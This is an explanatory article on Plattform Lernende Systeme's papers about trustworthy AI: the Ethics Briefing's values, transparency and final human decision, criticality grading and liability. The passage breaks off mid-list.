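# Plattform Lernende Systeme on trustworthy, human-centred and ethical AI

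## The platform, its ethics and law working group, and the Ethics Briefing

Plattform Lernende Systeme ("Learning Systems Platform") is a German network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence from universities, companies and civil society. The federal research ministry founded it in 2017. Its members write papers on how Germany should develop and use AI. One of its seven working groups, on IT security, privacy, law and ethics, deals with what makes an AI system trustworthy. That group's most general paper is the *Ethik-Briefing* ("Ethics Briefing", 2020), by Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist at the University of Tübingen, and three other academics. The Ethics Briefing moves from values such as self-determination and justice to specific steps that developers, companies, citizens and lawmakers can take.

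Plattform Lernende Systeme takes its name from "learning systems", which its early mission statement, *Selbstverständnis und Ziele der Plattform*, defines as machines, robots and software that use data to carry out abstractly described tasks without anyone programming each step.

### A network between ministry and industry

The idea for the platform came from acatech, the German academy of engineering, and from an expert forum on autonomous systems. The ministry's stated reason, in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Fortschrittsbericht 2020* (2020), was that AI research must put people at its centre, and that experts from science, business and civil society should discuss ethics, law and sustainability alongside technical innovation. In 2020 the platform also had an industrial aim, which was to help Germany become an internationally leading supplier of technology. Plattform Lernende Systeme's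 *Mit KI zu Innovation und nachhaltigem Wachstum* (2022) described the goal as becoming a leading supplier of *trustworthy* AI.

The members work unpaid, and an office at acatech, with staff in Munich and Berlin, coordinates them. A steering committee sets the direction. According to the platform's progress report for 2024 and 2025, *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025), the research ministry appointed every member of that committee, and the research minister, Dorothee Bär, chairs it jointly with acatech's president, Claudia Eckert. The platform's description of itself as an independent broker overstates its independence in setting its agenda, though its papers do carry their writers' names.

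The platform was still active in late 2026. Its steering committee held its 17th meeting on 22 June, with the minister present, to discuss the government's new AI roadmap (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026). In September the platform published a white paper on AI agents in companies, which the science news service idw announced in *KI-Agenten in Unternehmen* (2026). A paper on how robots from different makers can work together followed at the end of October (idw, *Neue Wege zur Interoperabilität von Robotern*, 2026).

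These papers offer options and recommendations, none of them binding. Heesen and her co-authors describe their own measures as prompts that the reader has to weigh and choose from in each case. Binding rules come from legislation, above all the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI, which sets duties by level of risk. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, almost four years after the Ethics Briefing was published. Its first provisions have applied since February 2025 and include a duty on providers and operators to train their employees in the use of AI, as Plattform Lernende Systeme's *News* page notes.

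### The working group and its papers

The working group has two halves. In 2025 the cryptographer Jörn Müller-Quade, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and Detlef Houdeau, of the chipmaker Infineon, led the half on IT security and privacy. Heesen and Frauke Rostalski, a professor of criminal law and legal philosophy in Cologne, led the half on law and ethics. The leadership seems to have changed since. One undated page on the platform's website lists Peter Rost, of the security firm secunet, alongside Müller-Quade, and another lists Christoph Bieber, of the Center for Advanced Internet Studies, and Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, of Dresden University of Technology, as the heads of law and ethics.

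Academics dominated the law and ethics side in 2025. Plattform Lernende Systeme listed 22 people there, including the heads, and only three worked for companies: Deutsche Telekom, IBM and SAP. The security side had more members from industry, as well as members from two public authorities, the Federal Office for Information Security and the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein. Although the group wrote about people affected by AI, neither side included an organisation representing them, such as a trade union or a consumer association. Unions sat in the platform's working group on work, and an association for people with disabilities and chronic illness sat in the one on health.

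In April 2019, Müller-Quade and colleagues published the group's first paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit*, which assesses how AI helps and threatens IT security. Later that year, Susanne Beck and colleagues wrote about AI and discrimination, and in spring 2020 Heesen and colleagues wrote about the certification of AI systems. The Ethics Briefing came out in October 2020, followed in 2021 by the white paper on criticality, a measure of how dangerous an AI system could be in a given context. In July 2024 the group published on generative AI in elections, and in September 2024 on AI in the courts.

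### The scheme of values

Heesen wrote the Ethics Briefing with Tobias Matzner of Paderborn, Alexander Roßnagel of Kassel and Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who also heads the German parliament's office of technology assessment. They begin by arguing that a lack of trust is a main reason why people do not accept AI, and they cite surveys in support. In one, almost 60 per cent of respondents would rather forgo a smart home with AI in it, partly because they feared a loss of autonomy. In another, nearly three quarters wanted ethical principles to carry high or very high weight in product development. These figures show unease, but the briefing gives no evidence on whether a more ethical development process would remove it.

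The scheme starts from the principle that people should always develop and use AI to promote the common good, and should balance particular interests against the good of the community. Grunwald described a looser aim in the press release, acatech's *Develop and apply AI responsibly* (2020): ethically legitimate applications and, "ideally", the common good. The looser version is easier to defend, because a program that sorts holiday photographs is hardly unethical, even though it does little for the community.

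Three basic assumptions come next, and they apply before any particular value is considered. Those who use AI must avoid harm to individuals, communities and the environment, or minimise it where a small harm brings a larger benefit, with special care for life and health. The systems, and the conduct of everyone who builds, sells or applies them, must comply with all existing law. Systems must also be technically robust, meaning reliable enough never to pose an unacceptable safety risk. Only the rule on harm explicitly permits a trade-off, although the rule on robustness also leaves room for one by excluding only "unacceptable" risks.

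On this basis, the Ethics Briefing sets out three values. Each has principles that spell it out and preconditions, technical or otherwise, that must be met to put it into practice.

| Value | Principles | Necessary preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Promoting autonomy; taking responsibility | Explainability; comprehensibility; a variety of products on the market; open interfaces and compatible systems |
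| Justice | Equality; freedom from discrimination; diversity; fair access to the benefits of AI; sustainability | Duties to give information throughout development and use; clear attribution of responsibility and accountability |
| Protection of privacy and personality | Privacy as retreat from the public; anonymity as privacy in public; control over one's own data; integrity of personal identity | Transparency about data; minimal collection and processing of data; privacy by design |

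The Ethics Briefing bases both explainability and the rule that a person takes the final decision on self-determination. It also links self-determination to the structure of the market. It argues that powerful AI systems cost a great deal to build, so large firms will own the successful ones, and customers and small businesses who depend on a near-monopolist will have little control over their own choices. It therefore calls for open interfaces, which let one firm's software work with another's. It also wants policymakers to adapt competition law to the digital economy and make it practical for people to take their data elsewhere.

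The Ethics Briefing treats privacy as dependent on context. A doctor who stores a patient's health data may be doing what the patient expects, while a company that collects the same data for advertising violates the patient's privacy. The briefing argues that legal rules alone cannot protect privacy and that engineers have to build the protection into the technology, an approach called "privacy by design".

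### Who should do what

The authors address their measures to four groups:

- Developers are companies that build AI systems.
- Providers put AI systems into their products without having built them.
- Users are companies and public bodies that apply AI in dealing with customers or citizens, and sometimes the citizens themselves.
- Affected persons are those on whom a system has direct effects, a company's employees as well as its customers.

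National and European policymakers also have a role, through legal measures. The paper is mainly for developers, providers and users, and acknowledges that the boundaries between roles blur. A clerk at the employment office is a user when she works with AI, and an affected person when a bank uses it to rate her credit. The platform's material is also inconsistent about who should tell people how autonomous a system is. The German text assigns this task to providers, while the English summary, Heesen's *Ethics Briefing*, assigns it to developers.

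One case illustrates the division of labour. A large firm sorts job applications with an algorithm trained on the records of people the firm had successfully hired over ten years. Most of them were men, so the algorithm learned to treat being male as an advantage, and it marks women down without the personnel staff knowing. The value at stake is justice, and the principle is freedom from discrimination.

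Heesen and her co-authors recommend that developers either filter discriminating variables such as skin colour out of the training data and disclose how they did it, or use data that represent the relevant groups well enough. Developers should also disclose where the raw data came from and watch for new grounds of discrimination created by machine learning. Providers should check whether a system will affect groups in need of special protection. Users should keep AI out of areas with a high risk of discrimination and have a person spot-check its recommendations. Providers and users share responsibility for setting up a complaints channel. Policymakers can fix criteria for non-discrimination, set standards for certifying and auditing systems, and reorganise the federal anti-discrimination agency to deal with AI.

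The paper offers little advice for the woman who applied for the job. It says that affected persons should, wherever possible, withhold data that could lead to discrimination, or avoid discriminating systems. But she did not choose the firm's software and may not know it exists. The paper acknowledges that going without a technology has disadvantages, and it calls for enough variety on the market for people to choose freely, but a job applicant is not a customer in that market.

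The advice is also hard to reconcile with the Ethics Briefing's own principle of responsibility, which forbids anyone to shift a duty onto other people by pointing to those people's free choice. The briefing's example is a company that uses unreadable terms and conditions to hand its duty to protect privacy over to its customers. Yet under privacy, the briefing tells affected persons to take particular care to give their data only to reputable providers. Most of its privacy measures are addressed to others, however. It says developers should train systems as far as possible on anonymised or pseudonymised data, and providers and users should obtain consent that mentions the AI system and make it easy to withdraw. It adds that policymakers could regulate uses of AI directly instead of leaving them to providers' terms.

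### Conflicts between values, and the weight of risk

The Ethics Briefing acknowledges that realising one of the three values may mean cutting back on another, and that nobody can claim all three are equally achievable. It gives the example of an epidemic, in which individual self-determination may temporarily have to give way to equality if collective protective measures are urgently needed to guarantee equal health care for all.

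This gives a developer little guidance. The example does not involve AI, and the Ethics Briefing offers no procedure for weighing values beyond what the example implies, namely that a restriction should be necessary and temporary. Yet its own measures can conflict. To check whether training data represent women or ethnic minorities well enough, a developer needs to know who belongs to which group. Justice is a reason to collect this personal information, but the privacy preconditions would keep it to a minimum. The Ethics Briefing contains no ranking of values that would settle the matter, and it is hard to see how a general ranking could.

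As a rule of thumb, the Ethics Briefing recommends that developers give ethical principles more weight during development when the use of a system carries higher risks, though ideally they would observe these principles in low-risk applications too. acatech's press release quotes Heesen's example of a system in public administration that decides on social benefits, which she thinks demands a very high sense of responsibility. The rule comes without a scale of risk, a problem the working group took up in the criticality paper a year later.

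### The check with three companies

Four people from three firms were asked whether a company could work with all this. The firms, which all build AI systems and use them in their operations, were the software maker SAP, the telecommunications group Deutsche Telekom and the start-up datanizing, which sells a text analysis tool.

SAP had written an internal handbook on AI ethics, organised around seven values, for employees who develop AI or work with it. It covers everything from product strategy through the selection and storage of data to compliance checks in sales. An internal steering group and an external advisory board, which SAP set up at the end of 2018, developed the underlying guidelines. Deutsche Telekom adopted binding AI guidelines in spring 2018. They require that responsibility for every AI system be clearly assigned and that customers be able to tell when they are dealing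 with one and which of their data it processes. The guidelines have some practical force because Telekom made them a step in the security and privacy assessment that its development projects already go through.

Datanizing's measures are more modest. Its customers are rarely AI experts, so the firm compares its product to a Swiss army knife for text analysis. It aims to be honest about the use of AI without requiring anyone to understand the whole system. It has also written a guide for people who want to move into AI from other fields, because its founder, Stephanie Fischer, thinks a small group of specialists cannot see what a diverse population needs.

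The three companies did not share the common worry that a firm which follows ethical principles will lose ground to competitors that do not. Fischer said that ethics can become a selling point. Thomas Schauf of Telekom pointed to the coronavirus app that his company and SAP took over in 2020 from a consortium whose hasty work had raised concerns about secrecy and data protection. The two firms then worked openly, partly to win acceptance for the app.

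This is very little evidence. All three firms belonged to the platform, so they had already chosen to take part in a public project on responsible AI, and Schauf worked in public and regulatory affairs. A company that had dropped an ethical safeguard because it cost too much would be unlikely to be in this sample. The publication contains no questionnaire and no figures on costs or sales, so the finding on competition is only the opinion of people with a reason to hold it. The interviews also cover only developers and providers, not public authorities that use AI or people about whom an AI system had made a decision. They do show that guidelines, handbooks and review steps of this kind existed in German companies by 2020. Heesen and her co-authors claim to offer only a first impression, and they add that the question of state regulation still arises in each individual case.

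## Transparency, explainability and human control

The Ethics Briefing derives the need for transparency from self-determination. Heesen and her co-authors argue that people can make free and responsible decisions only if they know that they are dealing with an AI system and how it works. AI can strengthen self-determination by helping people decide, but automated decisions about people can restrict it, especially when those people do not know that a machine is deciding or under what conditions. A woman who does not know that software rated her loan application has no reason to ask which data it used or to contest the result.

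How much someone needs to know about an AI system depends on their role and on the system's task and field of use. People affected by a system, such as loan applicants, should learn that software rated them but need no technical detail, while the bank employee who supervises the software has to understand how it works. This spares applicants documents they could not use, but it leaves them relying on a supervisor who usually works for the bank. The briefing's remedy is public oversight. It says policymakers can require transparency by law for highly critical applications, strengthen the supervisory authorities and create complaints offices.

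### Making results comprehensible

Heesen and her co-authors separate transparency from comprehensibility (*Nachvollziehbarkeit*), which requires that everyone involved can follow which data a system processes and why it reaches particular results. To achieve this, somebody has to translate the technical facts into terms that make sense in the affected person's life. Publishing the source code, the data or the goal the system is set to optimise is not enough. The loan applicant, for example, might hear that her rent is too high for her income instead of receiving a table of statistical weights.

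The EU Court of Justice took much the same view on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. *Nachvollziehbare KI* (Samek and Schmid, 2025) reports that the judgment gives people a right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to an explanation of the procedure and principles that actually led from their data to a particular result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, so a company cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula. For automated decisions of this kind, people now have an enforceable right to the translation that the Ethics Briefing recommended in 2020.

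Whether developers can deliver it is a technical question, and the platform devoted a white paper to it. Wojciech Samek, Ute Schmid and their colleagues belong to a different working group, on technology and data science. Samek and Schmid distinguish models that a person can follow directly, such as a small decision tree, from "black boxes" such as large neural networks, whose inner workings are too entangled to follow. For black boxes, researchers have developed several methods of explanation:

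- They change parts of the input, such as single words or pixels, and measure how much the output shifts.
- They build a simple model that imitates the black box, and explain the simple model.
- They look for a counterfactual, a similar case in which the system would have reached a different result.
- They search inside the network for groups of artificial neurons that correspond to a concept, which may also let them intervene there.

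Explanation methods that only match inputs to outputs can give a wrong account of the model. Researchers therefore test an explanation for faithfulness (whether it agrees with the model's real behaviour) and robustness (whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly). Users can also ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but the reply comes from the same unreliable process as the answer.

The Ethics Briefing demands that everyone involved be able to follow why a system reached its result, which is more than current methods can guarantee. Samek and Schmid say that a complete explanation of a complex system is unrealistic and often unnecessary. They compare such systems to guide dogs. Nobody knows in detail how a guide dog recognises a zebra crossing, but people can trust that its trainers prepared it well. The comparison suits systems whose failures are easy to notice better than it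 suits credit scoring, where a rejected applicant may never find out that the system was wrong.

The platform's papers also differ on the trade-offs of explainability. Bahlmann, Felix and Hahn (2024) write in *Vertrauen in KI-basierte Mobilität*, a white paper on trust in AI-based transport, that better explanations usually reduce performance and that anyone who demands them should weigh the extra effort. Rostalski and Janal, in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Recht* (2024), the working group's paper on AI in the legal system, want courts to check first whether a simpler, more interpretable system would suffice. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes.

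Both positions make sense in their own fields. A passenger in an automated car needs only a rough explanation, for example that the car slowed down because the traffic was hard to interpret, and more detail would overwhelm her during the journey. The engineers and authorities who investigate a crash need a much fuller explanation. In court, the parties need the reasons in order to decide whether to appeal, so it may be worth giving up a little accuracy for a model that they and the judge can follow.

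### Who has to do what

Heesen and her co-authors turn these aims into measures for each group.

| Group | Information and explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Design explainable systems; monitor the whole development process; appoint an ombudsperson | Leave the final decision to a person; build in a safe way to abort a process |
| Providers | Disclose whether and how far their products use AI; state the software's degree of autonomy; set up a public AI register | State that a person is always responsible for decisions based on an algorithm's recommendation; train staff who work with AI |
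| Developers and providers | Keep records of development and training data; offer the public basic education about AI | Involve the people whom a system affects in its development and use |
| Users | Prefer products that are open about their use of AI; tell affected persons about it | Spot-check recommendations; prevent over-reliance |
| Affected persons | Take up the information on offer and ask for more | Complain, alone or together, if it is missing |

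Keeping the training data and development history matters most when something has gone wrong, because an investigator can use them to trace a decision back and check it. If they are missing, a person who complains about an unfair result may have only their own account to set against the machine's output.

The ombudsperson is a weaker safeguard. This person or office is supposed to check neutrally whether the developer has met its obligations and impose sanctions if it has not, but the developer makes the appointment. The briefing does not specify what the sanctions could be, or what would protect an ombudsperson who imposed them on the employer.

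The AI register has a similar flaw. Providers would create it with other companies and public bodies and enter their own products, so that consumers could look up where AI is in use. A provider that wanted to hide its use of AI could leave its product out. The AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to register many high-risk systems in an EU database. Its narrower scope is probably an advantage, because so much software now contains some AI that consumers would learn very little from a register of all of it.

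### The final human decision

The Ethics Briefing's main rule on control is that developers should design AI systems so that a human always makes the final decision (*Letztentscheidung*). Heesen and her co-authors consider an exception for automated decisions that are guaranteed to work solely to the user's advantage. They also exempt systems that neither interact with people nor affect them, for instance in industry, but developers must still design these systems so that it is clear who is responsible for a decision.

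The exception for advantageous decisions is not entirely clear. The briefing's "users" are mostly organisations, but a decision that is sure to benefit a bank is not necessarily good for its customer, so "users" here presumably means citizens. Even then, few decisions are guaranteed to benefit them. Instant approval of a loan, for example, can harm a borrower who cannot repay it. The exception fits small matters best, such as an automatic refund for a late train.

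The limits of the industrial exception are also unclear. A program that sorts metal parts has no contact with people, but if it passes a cracked brake disc, it may severely affect someone a year later. The requirement to keep responsibility clear is useful here because it still applies when the developer has misjudged a system's effects.

The briefing uses cancer treatment to illustrate how the rules should work together. In this scenario, AI systems help doctors confirm a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and may assist in an operation. The doctors and the patient know that a system is involved in the diagnosis and makes recommendations. A group of human specialists has the decisive say on which treatment to recommend, and doctors make the important decisions in consultation with the patient.

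This covers disclosure and the final decision, but not comprehensibility. It does not include what the specialists learn about the system's reasons, or what they do when the system contradicts them. Samek and Schmid quote another platform paper from 2020, by Müller-Quade and colleagues on medicine, that fills part of the gap. Müller-Quade and colleagues write that doctors must be able to question a result, and that the system must give them accurate reasons they can interpret. Doctors should treat its output as one consideration alongside their own knowledge and experience. Müller-Quade and colleagues also warn that too much explanation could overwhelm doctors and patients with information.

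The cancer case suits the rule because several specialists have time to confer. Driving is much harder. An automated car that brakes for a cyclist affects people, and nobody can guarantee that its decisions benefit only the passenger, so it falls under neither exception. Yet no human can approve each use of the brakes. Bahlmann and colleagues, whose paper the working group helped to write, want such systems to be introduced gradually and tested over the long term. They also want users to be able to correct a function such as a lane-keeping assistant, and the system to learn from these corrections as long as the result stays safe and legal. This is a reasonable form of human control, but a person no longer makes the final decision in each case, so the working group has in effect moved away from the word "always" for driverless cars.

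### Stopping the machine and checking its work

The Ethics Briefing tells developers to build in procedures for safely aborting AI-controlled processes. Stopping abruptly can create a new danger, for example if a car switches itself off on a motorway. Detlef Houdeau, from the security half of the working group, has called for an emergency stop in every AI system. The AI Act combines the two ideas by requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and that it then halts in a safe state.

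A stop button is less useful for software that makes or prepares decisions about people. By the time someone notices that a recruitment program has been marking women down, it may have rejected hundreds of them. Stopping it protects later applicants, but the company needs good records to find the women already rejected and reconsider their cases.

Besides spot checks, the briefing asks users to arrange work so that "constant pressure to check" prevents staff from trusting the system too much. These measures are a little at odds with the main rule, since spot checks would add little if a person really weighed every recommendation before deciding. The briefing seems to assume that people will sometimes accept a recommendation without weighing it.

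### Does human review work?

Rostalski and Janal describe automation bias, the tendency to prefer a machine's suggestion and ignore information that contradicts it. They mention the 2023 American lawsuit Mata v. Avianca, in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT for precedents and submitted them to the court. The opposing lawyers discovered that the cases did not exist. The lawyer had complete control over what he filed and a professional duty to get it right, but he had not checked that the cases were real.

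Evidence from transport raises a problem for any rule that makes a person the last safeguard. Bahlmann and colleagues cite studies suggesting that drivers who expect too much of a partly automated car may become less careful, knowingly or not. They also cite a 2016 US government report, which put the use of automation at about 90 per cent of flight time and found it unclear whether pilots were getting enough training and experience to keep their manual flying skills. The better a system performs, the less practice people get at the task they must take over when it fails. Intervention can also cause harm, for example when a driver startled by a lane-keeping assistant wrenches the wheel back and raises the risk of an accident.

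These examples show that human review can fail, but not how often. Rostalski and Janal report no experiment on how judges behave when a system advises them, so the size of the problem in German courts is unknown. They do offer a more demanding standard for the final human decision, which matters most in the courts.

Their main example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The judge makes the final decision on early release, but Rostalski and Janal write that judges must give separate reasons for departing from the program's recommendation, so agreeing with it takes less work than disagreeing. The manufacturer also treats the algorithm as a trade secret, so neither the judge nor the offender can see how the score was calculated. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared predictions with actual reoffending in 7,000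 Florida cases and found that the software tended to rate black defendants as a higher risk. The same year, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that judges there must be warned about the software's limits. Such warnings may make judges more cautious, but they still cannot check a particular score.

Rostalski and Janal conclude that judges must give reasons when they follow an AI recommendation as well as when they reject it. They want the parties to learn these reasons, along with the factors the system used and how it weighted them. Judges also need enough time, since an overworked judge may accept the system's answer by default. They must remain able to decide and justify a case without AI. Lay judges need particular protection because they may find it harder to contradict a computer.

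This is the best account of human control in the platform's papers because it deals with the conditions under which a person decides, while the Ethics Briefing is mostly about whether a person decides at all. But courts would adopt such software largely to save time, and judges will save less of it if they have to reflect on every recommendation and give reasons for following or rejecting it. The paper is more favourable towards systems that play no part in the verdict. Since late 2022, a program called OLGA has sorted lawsuits over manipulated diesel engines at the higher regional court in Stuttgart, which had about 13,000 of them at the time. It extracts details that lawyers chose in advance, such as engine type and mileage, and assigns each case to a group, leaving the legal work to the judges.

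### Judgments by consent

Rostalski and Janal hold that the German constitution rules out fully automated judgments, since only a human being may act as a judge. If lawmakers ever wanted to allow them, they would have to require consent from both parties, or from the accused in a criminal trial, even in trivial cases. Anyone who refused would get a human judge and must suffer no disadvantage. Courts should begin with clearly defined, unproblematic cases. Possible exclusions include cases involving long prison sentences and disputes over child custody.

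Consent is a new ground for giving up the final human decision. The Ethics Briefing does not include it, and it fits poorly with the briefing's ban on shifting duties onto others by citing their free choice. The argument for robot judges is that courts are overloaded and machines would deliver results faster. If a human judge takes two years and the machine two days, a plaintiff who needs the money will hardly feel free to refuse the machine. The ban on disadvantages would have to cover long delays, so the state would still have to pay for enough human judges.

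### Do explanations help?

If people tend to go along with machines, explanations might help them notice when they should not. Samek and Schmid consider explanations of a system's output decisive for making informed decisions and for supervising more autonomous systems effectively. They aim for calibrated trust, neither too much nor too little. They support their view with studies in which users received explanations and corrected the system in return, which improved models for detecting cancer and finding defects in factory products.

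That is evidence that explanations help experts repair a model, but it does not establish that they help a doctor decide about a patient. Samek and Schmid point out that an unfaithful explanation can persuade a user that a correct result is wrong, and that an explanation that is hard to understand can cause unjustified distrust. They also think the relationship between interactive explanations and trust has not been researched enough.

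Bahlmann and colleagues doubt that explanation is the main source of trust. They think trust comes chiefly from using a system repeatedly and finding that it works. They cite a study at the carmaker PSA in which passengers came to trust a supposedly fully automated car by riding in it. This was a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a person secretly does the machine's work, so the passengers trusted an automated driver that did not exist. Good experiences can evidently create trust even when nothing shows that the technology is safe. This is a reason to judge explanations by whether they help people catch mistakes, not by how confident people feel afterwards.

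### What the law requires

The Ethics Briefing cites Article 22 of the GDPR as the legal basis for the final human decision. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It permits such decisions where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, which makes it looser in some respects than the briefing's rule. But it is also stricter in one respect, because it contains no general exception for decisions in the person's favour.

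Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk signs whatever the computer proposes, a human has formally decided. Rostalski and Janal argue that a judge who has to justify every departure from the software no longer decides in the sense of Article 22. The EU Court of Justice had ruled similarly in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

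For high-risk systems, the AI Act adds duties that apply even when a person makes the decision. Article 13, which Samek and Schmid quote, requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that operate them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act does not use the term "explainable AI", and Article 13 serves the operator, not the person affected by the decision. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output, but it does not ensure that an overworked clerk has time to do so.

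The Ethics Briefing's demands for explainability and human control can also conflict in law. The right to an explanation that the court set out in C-203/22 applies to automated decisions. A bank that follows the briefing and leaves the final decision to an employee may therefore owe its customer less of an explanation under the GDPR than a bank that fully automates the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act narrows this gap for certain high-risk systems. It entitles people to a clear explanation of AI's role in a decision that has serious adverse effects on them, even if a human made it.

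## Grading risk and assigning liability

Explanations, records and human reviewers all cost money, and a spam filter doesn't need all of them. In November 2021 the working group and the platform's group on technology and data science proposed a way to decide which AI systems need strict rules. *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* (Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and twelve co-authors, 2021) responded to the draft AI Act, which the European Commission had presented that April.

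Plattform Lernende Systeme's central term is criticality, a system's potential danger in its context, which the Commission calls risk. The platform favours little or no regulation where criticality is low. As it rises, the state can demand transparency, audits or official approval, and it can ban the most dangerous uses.

In 2019, two of the co-authors, Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft of the technical university in Kaiserslautern, had already proposed sorting AI systems into five classes of regulation. A system's class depended on how much damage it could do and on whether people could get a wrong judgement corrected. Germany's Data Ethics Commission built on their scheme the same year.

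### Harm and freedom of action

Heesen and colleagues sort their criteria for criticality into two dimensions. Criticality rises with the possible harm to human life and other important legal interests, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. It falls as the individual gains freedom of action, meaning the ability to avoid, adjust or undo what the system does.

Plattform Lernende Systeme grades possible harm by its severity and likelihood. Severe harm can be material, such as an injury or damage to the environment, or immaterial, such as unfair treatment or a threat to democracy. It can affect individuals or society as a whole, and the platform thinks that harm to society can exceed the sum of the individual harms. The platform does not say how to weigh a broken leg against a breach of privacy, and leaves such weighting to a debate among everyone concerned.

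Likelihood is even harder to assess. Werner Damm, a co-author from the University of Oldenburg, explains that there is no reliable way to work out how often a learning system will make a wrong decision. The authors therefore consider how many people use a system and how often, since they expect wider and more frequent use to cause more cases of harm. They also consider how long a dangerous situation lasts and whether the user can end or contain it. Control usually becomes harder as a system is connected to more systems, because a false result can spread to programs that then act on it.

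Spread is a crude measure because it indicates the total number of accidents better than the danger of a single use. A reliable program with fifty million users could score worse than an unreliable one with five hundred. The authors acknowledge that a system in a single nuclear power station can do enormous damage, but they count this under severity.

| | Criteria in the Commission's draft | Additions by Heesen and colleagues |
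|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Harm caused or threatened; extent of its effects; chance of harming many people; chance of causing several kinds of harm | Harm to society as well as individuals; immaterial as well as material harm |
| Likelihood of harm | Number of users | Frequency of use; persistence of the danger; controllability |
| Freedom of action | Dependence on the result; vulnerability; reversibility; legal remedies | Opting out or changing the settings; practical ability to decide; choice on the market |

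Freedom of action thus has seven aspects, four from the Commission and three new ones. Share-trading software shows why they matter. acatech's press release *AI regulation* (2021) points out that such software leaves the owner more control if it recommends a sale than if it carries one out. In high-frequency trading, the software acts too fast for anyone to step in. Reversibility also varies. A customer can return a wrong online order, but nobody can undo a fatal crash, even if engineers later correct the car's software.

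The authors want people to be able to use the choices they formally have. A setting that users cannot understand gives them no real freedom. Clear information about the system lowers the need for regulation. A monopoly, or a law that makes a system compulsory, leaves people with hardly any freedom. Detlef Houdeau, who also called for the emergency stop, advises against any automated decisions where one provider has a monopoly and wrong judgements could do great damage overall.

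The authors do not always make clear whose freedom counts. They introduce opting out as an option for the people a system affects, but most of their wording is about users. With recruitment software these are different people. The employer can change the settings, switch the program off or buy another one, while the applicant can do none of this. An assessor who considered the employer's freedom would rate the program as fairly harmless. The scheme protects the applicant only if the assessor considers the applicant's freedom. The authors presumably intend this, since they also ask how dependent and vulnerable the affected people are.

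Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel warned in *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* (2020) that a threat to human life weighs heavily even if people have many ways to intervene. Conversely, a robot vacuum cleaner can work alone in an empty flat without causing concern, unless it collects data about the household and passes them on.

In that earlier paper, criticality determines which systems an independent body should have to certify. Spam filters need no certificate, but software that allocates university places does. A state body should certify credit scoring by companies with great market power. Self-driving cars need official approval, and the state might ban remote biometric identification.

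### One detector in two political settings

A program's criticality depends on the context in which it is used. In acatech's press release, Heesen gives the example of software that detects hate speech. It seems fairly unobjectionable at first, but the assessment is reversed if a totalitarian state uses it to find and eliminate critical statements.

Although the code is the same, the detector is more critical in the totalitarian state than in the democracy by nearly every criterion. Suppose a social network in the democracy uses it and deletes a harmless post by mistake. This restricts the writer's freedom of speech, but she can complain, go to court or publish the post elsewhere. In the totalitarian state, the police may use the same result to put her in prison. She cannot opt out, appeal to an independent court or move to a rival network. The detector covers the whole population, and the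 danger lasts as long as the government keeps it running.

The example supports the authors' main proposal to assess each use individually. They want a first assessment before a system goes on the market, and a new one whenever somebody combines two AI systems. But a company that sells a hate-speech detector may not know what its customers will do with it. The authors also exclude misuse for illegal purposes from their scheme, but a totalitarian state can make it legal to hunt down its critics. A European assessment could influence whether a company sells the software to such a state, but it could hardly influence what the state then does with it.

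If public authorities intend to introduce binding rules, they should assess criticality themselves or decide who does. Otherwise, companies or developers should assess it. This arrangement is somewhat circular, because the purpose of the assessment is to find out whether binding rules are necessary.

### Why the scheme has no fixed levels

The Commission's draft had four classes of risk. Heesen and colleagues do not define levels of their own, because they think nobody can yet measure the possible harm to society in advance or even describe it reliably. They call for more research and a public debate. Until then, two assessors could apply all the criteria to the same recruitment program and reach different results, and the paper offers no way to decide between them.

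Peter Dabrock, a co-author and professor of ethics in Erlangen, doubts in an interview in the same paper that more research will solve the problem. He sees two options if criticality changes whenever a system learns or its context shifts. Regulators can try to keep up, which he says requires a very dense set of rules and will hold back innovation. Or they can rely mainly on liability and consumer protection after the fact. In that case, he asks whether criticality helps make AI trustworthy, beyond a first check that a system is technically robust and suits its field.

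Dabrock worries most about false security. He thinks criticality can at best support a static, technical assessment within one field. If authorities certified a system as trustworthy on that basis, they would be promising more than they could deliver, and the people whose data the system uses would suffer. He wants those people to be able to check and control the use of their data quickly, if necessary through a trustee, and he wants liability rules that ensure someone remains responsible when several parties are involved.

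The paper's subtitle calls criticality a necessary but not sufficient building block. The paper proposes adding ex post measures, which take effect during or after a system's use. These include monitoring and complaints procedures that are quick, effective and easy to use. Authorities and companies have to prepare them in advance.

In principle, this addresses the problem of false security, but it leaves Dabrock's other question open. If complaints and liability provide most of the protection, the grading may add little. The paper's reason for acting early is that people who have suffered harm often lack the knowledge and resources to seek redress. This is a convincing reason to check systems such as recruitment software before use, but it does not require an elaborate grading scale.

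### Three responsibility chains

Some harm will occur despite any assessment, so Heesen and colleagues also want to settle in advance who is liable for it. They argue that liability should depend on who can best judge a risk, bear it and, if possible, remove it. The draft AI Act required one identifiable company to take legal responsibility for the finished product. Heesen and colleagues propose dividing responsibility more finely, along a "responsibility chain" that depends on who supplies the system to whom.

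Between businesses, the contract decides. A software company can agree with its customer that the customer is responsible for the system's results. The authors make exceptions for three areas that are critical to society:

- decisions in which the law demands freedom from discrimination, such as hiring;
- systems that affect people's personal or physical integrity, such as those in medicine;
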